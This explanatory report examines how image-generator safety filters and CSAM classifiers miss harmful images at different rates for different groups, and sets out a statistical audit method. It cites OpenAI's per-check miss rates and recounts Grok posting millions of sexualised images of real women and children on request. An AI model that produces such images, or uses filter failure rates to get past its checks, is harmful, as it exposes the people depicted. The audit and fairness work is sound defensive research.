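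OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has the most detailed figures on a generator's filters. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke forbidden images of every kind, including violence. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules. In thinking mode, where the system reasons and uses tools before it draws, the grader judged that 464 of 6,944 did. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows for single checks.

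| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the check on the finished image | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by the check on the prompt | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected for both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

The two checks failed almost independently. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 69% of the pictures that the image check missed and 78% of those that the image check caught, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

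These are real miss rates for a commercial output filter, but OpenAI does not break them down by the people depicted. The test was large enough for a simple comparison. If 300 of the 685 pictures had shown women and 300 men, a six-percentage-point gap in the image check's miss rate would have been unlikely to arise by chance. The automated grader could also hide a gap if it missed the same harmful pictures of one group that the filter missed.

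The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives less detail about the filters, because OpenAI reports only the final outcome and not what each check missed. The share of sexual prompts that ended in a forbidden image fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% and 0.52% for the two new models. Those percentages are consistent with four, two and one such images in a test of 193 prompts. The differences are not statistically significant, and there are too few failures to break down by demographic group. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

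Developers who build on OpenAI's models can use its free moderation model to screen text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of harm, six of which accept images, but gives accuracy figures only for text. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and doesn't give the miss rate at any one of them. The fairness tests are also about text. To stop the model from treating the mention of a group as a sign of hate, OpenAI trained it on sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. Training on these sentences can't correct a tendency to score photographs of women too high.

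The exception is the model card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November for a new CSAM classifier.

| Product | Errors in screening images | Errors by depicted group | Diversity of people drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | Yes | No | Gender, race, skin tone |
| Imagen 3 | Only a comparison with Imagen 2 | No | Gender, age, skin tone |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Yes, for each check | No | No |
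| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Final outcome only | No | No |
| OpenAI's moderation model | No, text only | No | Draws no pictures |
| OpenAI's CSAM classifier | Yes | Age, race, sex | Draws no pictures |

### A published gap in detecting abuse images

OpenAI's classifier looks for new CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped train and test it on tightly controlled material from past cases. The card reports detection rates for different groups of children, which public tests of abuse classifiers had lacked.

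*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The signal was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image tagged Black (38.7%) as one tagged with another group (9.7% to 15.5%).

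This gap is wider than the one in the invented threshold example, where group B's harmful images scored half a standard deviation lower than group A's. If the scores followed the same bell-shaped curves, images tagged Black would score on average 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than images of the other groups.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap unless the test contained very few images tagged Black. Even with only 31 such images, 19 of them flagged, the true detection rate would probably be between 44% and 76%, still below the lowest rate for any other group. The race tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. But random mistakes in the tags would usually make a real gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together.

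The cause is harder to establish. The training data may have contained few images of Black children, or the test images of them may have been darker, more blurred or less explicit. Comparing images of similar quality and content would help to separate these explanations. For at least this one tool, the result supports the claim in Safe Online's summary of REPHRAIN's work that some tools miss children from under-represented backgrounds more often. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in other child-safety classifiers, but the makers of those classifiers publish no comparable cards, so OpenAI's classifier could be better or worse than its competitors. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police database, may have different gaps.

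Overall results would not have revealed the problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the new classifier on images users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool, saving reviewers a great deal of work, while finding about as many abusive ones. But the number of abusive images found could stay the same even if the new classifier found more images of white children and fewer of Black children.

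The early users' results have the same limit. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, and at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Both figures cover only images the classifier flagged. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this is a single rate for all such cases.

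OpenAI is offering the classifier free to vetted organisations. If many platforms adopt it instead of each using a different tool, an image that gets past one platform is more likely to get past the others.

### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a repost of an Independent article. Users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

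The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, studied a slightly longer period of 11 days, in which Grok made about 4.6 million images. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, sexualised adults or children. Scaled up to all the images, that is about three million.

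CCDH's higher percentage doesn't contradict The New York Times's, because CCDH counted sexualised images of anyone and the newspaper counted only those of women. CCDH put the number showing women at almost two million, about two thirds of its total and close to the newspaper's 1.8 million.

With a random sample of 20,000, the 65% figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. Misclassification is a larger concern. If the AI was more likely to label a picture sexualised when it showed a woman, as several NSFW classifiers are, the women's share would be too high. This is unlikely to change the overall finding, since many users explicitly asked for undressing or sexual poses.

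The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH put the number of sexualised images that appeared to show children at about 23,000, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, while Newswav reports almost 25,000. The lower figure is 0.5% of all the images and implies only about 100 in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate also depends on judging age from appearance. If some teenage girls were classified as adults, they would be in the women's total instead. Checking every image flagged as showing a child by hand would remove false positives but would not find these girls.

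X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after the second change.

The episode reveals little about the accuracy of any classifier, because a filter misses an image only if the image breaks the rule the filter is meant to enforce. If a company allows users to put a stranger in a bikini, its filter can work as intended and still leave the woman in the photograph unprotected. Blocking such images requires a stricter rule, since a more accurate classifier would still allow them.

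### Forty million images on CivitAI

Grok's images came from one company's product over a few days. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) instead looked at a setting where people use open generators and choose what to share. They collected data on 40.6 million images and about 231,000 models from CivitAI, a website where people share generators and adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that teaches a generator a style, a subject or one person's face.

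The share of images that CivitAI rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These ratings cover all the images and come from Amazon's image software, other NSFW classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinic estimated age and gender only for a sample of 40,636 images, about 0.1% of the total. They used MiVOLO, a model that can estimate both even when a face is hidden, and found 29,073 people.

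| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Relative number of people | 6.24 | 1 |
| Images above the mildest rating | 85.4% | 73.7% |
| Average estimated age | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Standard deviation of estimated age | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Together, the first two rows imply that about seven times as many images of women as of men were rated above the mildest level. Almost all of that difference arises because people made more pictures of women. Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men. But even if the true share of images above the mildest level were 73.7% for both sexes, the ratio would still be more than six to one.

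The ages depend much more on the software. The average of 23.7 doesn't show how many of the figures look like minors. If the women's ages followed a normal curve with the average and spread in the table, 13% would be under 18. That share would be 24% if MiVOLO's estimates were two years too high, and 7% if they were two years too low. A two-year error, which would not affect the comparison between women and men, could therefore nearly double the share of apparent minors or roughly halve it. These percentages are not estimates of how many minors appear on CivitAI, because the real distribution may have a different shape.

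Wagner and Cetinic warn that the software may have counted some stylised figures as people, and "anime" is among the most common tags on the site's models. They also expect error rates to differ for darker-skinned people. MiVOLO has no category for non-binary people.

The models on the site help explain why women dominate the pictures. Creators tagged 21% of the models labelled "woman" as "sexy", but only 1.3% of the adapters labelled "man". Wagner and Cetinic also prompted the ten most downloaded full generators with only the word "woman" or "man". Most of the women in the resulting pictures were nude, although the prompt didn't ask for nudity, while many of the men wore professional clothes.

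About 15% of the adapters, or 33,804, imitated real people. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify them and kept a person only if all three agreed on gender and at least two agreed on the name and country. That left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. Most had links to rich countries, particularly the United States, Britain and Japan. The method can identify only people with a public record, so a classmate or former partner would not appear in these figures. CivitAI later banned content that imitates real people, but about 5,000 of the models reportedly moved to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models.

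### The missing denominator

Women appear in most of these sexualised images in the counts from Grok and CivitAI, but the counts can't show whether filters miss a larger share of harmful images of women than of men. A miss rate is the share of all harmful images that a filter fails to block, and outsiders can't see the ones it blocked. As the formula for expected harm shows, a higher count for one group could come from more attempts, a more compliant generator or a higher miss rate.

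Suppose 900 harmful images of women and 100 of men reach the public, and the generator complies with every attempt. All of these invented cases fit:

| Attempts against women | Attempts against men | Miss rate, women | Miss rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 45% | 5% |
| 18,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 10% |

In the first case, users target women nine times as often as they target men, and the filter treats both sexes alike. In the second, the filter causes the whole disparity. In the third, the filter protects women better than men, yet nine times as many images of women get through. Better training data would help most in the second case. In the other two, the company would do more good by restricting the feature or acting against the users who abuse it.

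A miss rate cannot be calculated for CivitAI, even in principle, because many users generate images on their own computers with no filter. The shared images also include only those that people chose to upload. A miss rate would make more sense for Grok. Users made many of the requests in public posts, so researchers could try to count how often Grok refused and compare the people in the photographs. They would miss deleted posts and private requests in the app, so only xAI could do the full count.

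Miss rates calculated per attempt from a company's own logs could also hide unequal protection. Suppose a user tries ten times to undress a woman in a photo, and the filter blocks the first nine attempts. The miss rate is 10%, but the woman is still exposed. If users persist longer with pictures of women than with pictures of men, equal miss rates per attempt will leave a larger share of targeted women than of targeted men exposed. Counting by targeted person as well as by attempt would show this difference.

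OpenAI's figures for its CSAM classifier include the images it missed, so readers can compare miss rates between groups, but they don't show how many abuse images of each group a platform receives. If a platform received 1,000 abuse images, 100 of them of Black children, the published rates imply that the classifier would miss about 39 of those 100 and between 87 and 140 of the other 900. Black children would then appear in 10% of the abuse images the platform received and 22% to 31% of those the classifier missed.

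## How to audit a classifier for unequal protection

OpenAI's figures for its CSAM classifier show that a company can measure how often it misses abuse images of different groups. For others to be able to check and repeat such a measurement, the audit needs a fixed procedure:

1. State the harm and whom the classifier should protect from it.
2. Choose the error to measure.
3. Collect harmful and harmless images of each group.
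4. Label which group each person belongs to and whether each image is harmful.
5. Run the whole system at the threshold the operator uses.
6. Report each group's miss rate with its margin of error.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change.

Auditors should write down their groups, labels and statistical tests before they see any results. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, pick the comparison that makes the classifier look best.

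### Choosing the harm and the error

"Unsafe images" is too broad a category for an audit because it covers gore, hate symbols and sexual images, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. It is more useful to specify a harm and the person harmed, such as an image generator turning a clothed photograph of a real woman into a nude one. The classifier protects the woman in the photograph, so the audit has to group images by who appears in them, not by who uses the product.

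Protection from this harm depends on the miss rate. Auditors should measure false alarms too, because a classifier that flagged everything would miss nothing.

DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes how a team at the Open University chose two fairness measures for a system that alerts tutors about students, after weighing the types of error and how serious they were. One was equal opportunity, which for an abuse classifier means equal miss rates across groups. The other compares the share of each group that the system selects. This is a poor measure for an abuse classifier when abusive images are more common for some groups.

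### Explicit images of consenting adults

Researchers can recruit consenting adults, in equal numbers from each group, to supply explicit photographs for testing. They can ask the participants their age, sex and ethnicity instead of guessing. If the participants allow it, other auditors can use the same photographs to check the results.

Photographs of volunteers may be easier to classify than abusive ones, because volunteers choose to pose, often in good light, while someone who films a person secretly may get a dark or partial view. Auditors also can't use photographs of adults to measure how often a classifier misses children.

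Explicit images scraped from the web are a poor substitute for images collected with consent. The developers of NudeNet, one of the nudity classifiers tested on paintings, trained it on more than 700,000 scraped images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the collection contained child sexual abuse images. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, more than 120 of them showed known victims, and over 250 academic works had cited or used the collection.

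### Matched synthetic pairs

A matched pair is two versions of a picture that differ in one attribute, such as skin tone. Pose, clothing and background stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in scores. Matched pairs avoid the main weakness of the photograph audit by Leu and colleagues, which compared different pictures of women and men.

Pairs can also reduce the number of images an audit needs. Suppose a classifier misses both versions in 4% of pairs, only the darker-skinned version in 6% and only the lighter-skinned version in 1%. The miss rates are then 10% for darker-skinned versions and 5% for lighter-skinned ones. An audit would have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with about 218 pairs, or 436 images. With unrelated images, it would need about 870.

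An audit that relies on edited inputs has to check that the edits worked. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used an image-editing model to change the apparent gender of people in photographs. Five annotators checked the results against nine facial features, including the jawline and hairline, so that the researchers could discard failed edits.

When an auditor edits a picture to change an attribute such as skin tone, the classifier may react to the editing instead of the attribute. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made skin lighter or darker in small steps and tested how four models rated the quality of the pictures. On 54 generated pictures, one of the models, LAION-Aesthetics, gave clearly higher scores to the darker versions. On 210 real photographs, it gave slightly higher scores to lighter skin. But the unedited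 photographs generally scored highest, and changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount. An auditor who used only generated faces would have reported a bias toward darker skin that did not hold for real ones.

Xu's models rate quality and do not detect nudity, but an audit of an NSFW classifier could use the same controls. Auditors should edit each attribute in both directions, make an equally large change to the background for comparison, and repeat part of the test on real photographs. For some attributes, it may be impossible to make pairs of images that differ in nothing else. Xu changed body type by stretching or narrowing the torso, which also distorted the picture, so the test could not separate the effect of body type from that of the distortion.

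Auditors can check generated test images with a method from medical research. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of skin lesions and compared three cancer classifiers' detection rates on these pictures and on a real dataset. They concluded that highly realistic generated images can help with fairness testing. Auditors of NSFW classifiers could make the same comparison using photographs of consenting adults.

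Pairs should also cover several settings, because a gap can change direction between them. One project in DSIT's report tested language models on nearly identical CVs with different names. One model favoured women for a job in human resources and men for a job in software engineering. An image classifier could similarly have opposite gaps for images set in bedrooms and on beaches, and an average over both could hide them.

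### Evaluation inside a police or hotline facility

Only organisations authorised to hold CSAM can measure how often a classifier misses real abuse images. Developers can send their software to one of these organisations, as in the Brazilian tests, and receive totals without seeing the images. The organisation can test the software on faceless, blurred and badly lit images that tests with volunteers or generated pictures are unlikely to include. It may also know the true age of victims whom the police have identified.

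The test set will cover only the kinds of cases that police and hotlines have found. Outsiders also can't inspect the missed images, but the facility can partly make up for this by counting misses by image quality, explicitness and whether a face is visible, as well as by group. It should combine very small categories before releasing the counts, so that nobody can link a result to a particular child.

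An audit can combine the three sources. Matched pairs can show whether an attribute affects the score, photographs of adults can show whether the effect holds outside generated pictures, and a facility can measure whether children in some groups get less protection.

### Labelling skin tone

Auditors can ask volunteers how they identify, but must judge the people in most other images by appearance. Three ways of recording skin colour have different weaknesses.

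| Measure | What it records | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | Six types | Many earlier studies use it | Leans towards lighter skin |
| Monk | Ten shades | Covers a broader range of skin tones | Annotators in different regions use it differently |
| Lightness and hue | Two numbers calculated from pixels | Separates redder from yellower skin | Changes with the lighting |

The Fitzpatrick scale was created to predict how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It originally had four types, and dermatologists later added two darker ones. Neighbouring types in the middle of the scale can be hard to tell apart. In *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025), three annotators labelled thousands of faces but agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged them.

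The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-shade scale. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues tested it with trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines, who labelled 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. For 18 of the 19 people, the median label was within one shade of Monk's own. Agreement within each country was high, between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

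Ratings still differed by country. In a smaller test, photographers in India mostly gave one person shades 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States gave the same person shades 5 to 7. An audit that divided the scale at shade 5 could therefore put this person in a different group depending on where the annotators lived. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten labels per image, two from each of five regions, and say that five labels are probably enough for clear photographs.

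Abuse images may be harder to label than these portraits. For *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people in the United States label skin tone in portraits and medical photographs. Annotators agreed less about the medical photographs, most of which did not show a whole face. Switching between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales made no significant difference to agreement, so a finer scale won't solve the problem of hidden faces. The researchers also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels. Only nine explained their labeling method, measured the uncertainty in the labels and reported how many people had each skin tone.

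Software can measure colour without annotators. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, recommend recording lightness together with hue, which they calculate as an angle:

hue = arctan(yellowness / redness)

In one collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of the faces had light, reddish skin and only 6% had dark, yellowish skin. A scale that runs only from light to dark would not reveal how rare the second group is. But software measures lightness and hue from the colours in the picture, so a warm lamp can change the result. An audit could therefore use the Monk scale for its main groups and add lightness and hue to check for gaps within them.

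Wrong group labels make a real gap harder to find. Suppose the true miss rates are 5% and 10%, the groups are the same size, and annotators put 20% of each group's images in the other group. The measured rates would be 6% and 9%, and the audit would need almost three times as many images to detect the difference. Lafargue and colleagues propose a test that accounts for these errors. It repeats the comparison many times, each time randomly changing labels at the labelling software's error rate, and uses the median result. They designed it to check who appears in a dataset, but the idea could also apply to miss rates.

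### A proxy method for race

Auditors of image generators can also group pictures by race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) use jobs, places and surnames in their prompts instead of naming race. American courts and agencies accept these proxies as indirect evidence in discrimination cases. A typical prompt is for a picture of a person with the last name Charles.

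The researchers prompted three image generators with 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames, and made 100 pictures from each prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the apparent race of each person, and the researchers compared the results with census figures for the same job, place or surname. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap. The average difference was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

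The demographic labels were reliable for only some groups. On 300 pictures, two researchers' labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 and with Gemini's at an average of 0.72. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was 0.46, so a measured gap in protection for Hispanic people could easily come from the labels rather than the classifier.

The method measures whom a generator draws, not how often a filter misses harmful pictures of them, but its results can help auditors plan a test. Gemini labelled only 172 of the roughly 15,000 pictures from Imagen 4 Fast as showing Black people, so an audit of the filter would need to request Black people explicitly to get enough pictures of them. Auditors could also adapt the proxies to test the check on the written request, by comparing how often it blocks the same harmful request with different surnames.

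### Deciding which images are harmful

Measuring a miss rate requires reliable labels for both harm and group, but people from different backgrounds don't always agree on what is harmful. To study this disagreement, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues created DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 generated pictures with their prompts (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025). Their 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 of the groups judged each picture.

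Women tended to give higher harm scores than men. If a woman and a man rated comparable material, the probability that the woman's score would be higher was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. Both differences shrank when raters judged how harmful other people would find the picture.

The researchers then simulated ordinary safety labelling, in which five people rate each picture and their average rating determines whether it is flagged. For each type of harm, panels of women would probably flag 9 to 14 pictures that panels of men would pass. That is a small share of the dataset's 300 sexual, 250 violent and 450 biased pictures, but a gap in miss rates between groups can be just as small.

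DIVE also compares its diverse raters with two open image-safety models, Google's ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard, and with raters trained in safety policy. ShieldGemma 2 labeled 25% of the pictures unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and the trained raters 24%. All three labeled 115 of the sexual pictures safe and 51 unsafe, and their labels differed on the other 134. Measured against the diverse raters' most common score, both models and the trained raters missed many biased pictures but fewer sexual ones.

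These results overstate how often people disagree about ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose pictures that had divided earlier raters. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain. DIVE also sorts the raters into demographic groups, not the people shown in the pictures, so auditors can't use it to test whether ShieldGemma 2 or LlavaGuard protects some depicted groups less.

Biased labels can hide unequal protection. Suppose a test includes 100 harmful images of group A and 100 of group B. The annotators recognise all 100 as harmful for group A but only 80 for group B, perhaps because they mistake some of group B's children for adults.

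| | Harmful images | Labelled harmful | Caught by the classifier | Miss rate by the labels | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 76 | 5% | 24% |

The classifier learned from similar labels, so it makes the same mistake about the other 20 images of group B. The audit counts these images as correctly passed and reports equal protection. Collecting more images labeled the same way would only make this wrong result look more certain.

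Auditors can reduce the risk by using facts where they exist, such as a documented age. Where they need judgement, they should write a specific rule, recruit raters from several backgrounds and keep each rater's answer as well as the majority view. They can then recalculate the miss rates with the stricter raters' labels. If a gap appears only under those labels, they should report the gap with both sets of results.

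### Testing the system people use

A classifier's published accuracy may have been measured at a different threshold from the one in use, or on uncompressed images, so the audit should send images through the same route as a user's request, including resizing, age estimation and any check on the prompt. Auditors should record each layer's decision as well as the final result, because a gap between groups in the final result doesn't show which layer caused it.

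The format in which a computer stores a model's numbers can change whether the model passes an audit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, used a language model to predict who had a job. They kept the model and its threshold the same but ran it in a compressed format that companies use to save memory. The model then selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between women and men in the share selected fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. With a limit of five points, the model failed the audit in its original format and passed in the compressed one.

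Such reversals were uncommon in Zhang and Chu's study. Verdicts changed only where the limit already lay within the margin of error. No verdict changed in their main tests when they left the stored model untouched and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. They studied text and tables, so the effect on image classifiers may differ. But testing the version that users reach takes little work and removes the doubt.

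Outside auditors may be able to send only a limited number of requests. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) proposes analysing results as they arrive and comparing the gap between groups with a tolerance set in advance. The auditor can stop early if the answer is clear. This needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks, because an auditor who repeats an ordinary test until it shows a gap will often find one by chance.

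### How many harmful images an audit needs

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the harmful images of one group and 10% of another's. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a gap if it exists, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of harmful images needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

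Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and m is their average. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 10%, m is 7.5%, and the formula gives:

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

At about 435 harmful images per group, an audit of four intersectional groups, such as lighter- and darker-skinned women and men, needs about 1,740 images. Splitting each group into three age bands would make 12 groups and require about 5,220. The Brazilian police dataset has 836 abuse images in total.

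The number depends strongly on the size of the gap.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Harmful images per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 15.5% and 38.7% | 57 |

The last row uses OpenAI's miss rates for abuse images tagged as showing Black people and for the next-worst racial group. A gap that large would show up in an audit of a few dozen images per group, so even a small audit is worth doing, but it can't rule out a smaller gap that still doubles one group's risk.

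These numbers hold only if each image is an independent test. Abuse images often come in series, and a classifier that misses one picture of a child may miss the others. If each child appears in ten images and the results for the same child have a correlation of 0.2, the audit needs 2.8 times as many images, or 1,218 per group. Ten images each of 122 children would then give about as much information as one image each of 435 children.

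### Small groups and many comparisons

Four groups form six pairs. If all four have the same true miss rate and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 20%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair is tested at the 0.83% level. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, the auditor then needs 671 images per group instead of 435, or 2,684 in all.

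An audit with many groups can use a less strict correction than Bonferroni. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps. The procedure suits a first search for problems. Before a company publicly names a group as less protected, the Bonferroni correction or a second test on new images would give stronger evidence.

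*KAISEN* also flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, and calculates the smallest gap the audit could have detected. This keeps readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for a sign of equal protection. A classifier that misses none of 30 harmful images could still have a true miss rate of nearly 12%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes a similar calculation for groups of any size and finds that even an extreme result may be inconclusive when there are only a few cases.

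*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a way to estimate results for groups of fewer than 25 when more images are unavailable, using patterns across the other groups. For example, it could combine results for all women and all darker-skinned people to improve the estimate for darker-skinned women. However, this could understate a problem that affects only darker-skinned women.

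Pass-or-fail rules need particular care when a group is small. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a fixed limit on the gap gave different verdicts for a small group depending on how the researchers split the data. Using a confidence interval avoids this but can make the test too easy to pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a classifier if the interval for each group's gap includes zero. With very few images, the interval is so wide that almost any classifier would pass.

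A safer rule requires the whole confidence interval for the gap in miss rates to lie within a limit set in advance. If the measured miss rate is 5% for two groups with 435 images each, the true gap could plausibly be up to 2.9 percentage points in either direction. With 50 images each, it could be up to 8.5 points. Only the larger audit could support a claim that the gap is below three points.

### Reporting the worst-served group

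An average over all groups can hide a high miss rate in a small one, so the audit should also report the highest rate in any group. That number tends to be too high by chance, especially in small samples. If four groups all have a true miss rate of 5% and the audit uses 100 images from each, the highest measured rate will average 7.3%. The report should therefore give every group's result and its uncertainty interval.

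The table shows invented results for a nudity classifier, with 435 explicit and 1,000 harmless photographs of adults in each group.

| Group | Explicit images missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 22 | 5.1% | 3.4–7.5% | 3.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 44 | 10.1% | 7.6–13.3% | 2.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 20 | 4.6% | 3.0–7.0% | 1.2% |
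| Darker-skinned men | 30 | 6.9% | 4.9–9.7% | 1.1% |

The classifier misses twice as many explicit images of darker-skinned women as of lighter-skinned women. The gap is 5.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.8 after correcting for six comparisons. The gap between darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men is 3.2 points, which could be due to chance.

A less detailed audit would have missed the problem. The miss rate is 7.6% for all women and 5.7% for all men, a difference that chance could explain. On the harmless photographs, there is a clear gap between women and men but almost none between skin tones, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that skin tone made no difference.

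The audit report should also give the model version, threshold, numerical format and test date, and explain who labelled the images and how often they disagreed. When the developer changes any part of the system, auditors can run the old and new versions on the same images and count the images on which the results differ. DSIT's report also recommends continuous monitoring of fairness. Auditors should add new images each time, because a developer who sees the same test repeatedly can tune the classifier to it.

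### Responding to a gap

Publishing results by group can lead companies to improve their products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes how companies responded to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of software that guesses gender from faces. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. The companies named in the audit then updated their software and substantially narrowed the gap. An abuse classifier may be harder to improve, because few organisations can supply new training images.

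Developers can use the missed images' scores to help choose a response. If most of the 44 missed images of darker-skinned women scored just below the threshold, a slightly lower threshold for everyone would catch many of them. A company can make this change the same day, but the lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

If the missed images scored about the same as harmless ones, lowering the threshold would cause too many false alarms. The developer then needs more or better-labelled training images of the group. These must not include the audit images, or the next test will measure memorisation. Giving the group's existing images more weight in training is quicker, but DSIT warns that methods favouring disadvantaged groups may count as positive discrimination.

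Another layer of defence can reduce harm while the developer retrains the classifier. A check on the written request is more promising than a second image filter trained on the same data, which may miss the same images. Auditors then need to measure the combined system's miss rate for each group, since the extra layer may not reduce the ratio between those rates.

A company can also withhold the feature until the gap is smaller. This restricts lawful users the most, but it is easier to justify when a single miss can do lasting harm, as with tools that undress people in photographs. A narrow ban, like the one on editing photographs of children when GPT-4o's image generation launched, relies on a classifier, so it can still protect some groups less than others. Switching off photograph editing for everyone would avoid that problem, because the system would not have to judge who is in the picture.

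## Who may test and what the rules require

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so an auditor can't collect it to count what a classifier misses. Generating new images for the test is usually a crime too. Outsiders therefore can't measure the most serious gaps, and an independent team could not check the detection rates by race that OpenAI published for its CSAM classifier.

### Two kinds of test

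An organisation can run an abuse classifier on images that already exist, or it can ask an image generator for abuse images and count how many get past the filters. The law treats these tests differently. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may do what, mainly under American law.

| | General public | AI companies | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold abuse images | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
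| Train a model on them | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate them | No | No | No | Yes |

A company can therefore ask a hotline to run its classifier on real abuse images, as OpenAI did with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The hotline can't prompt an image generator for abuse images to see which ones the generator's output filter misses. Only the police may do that, and Kale and colleagues note that the police may lack the money or the technical skill.

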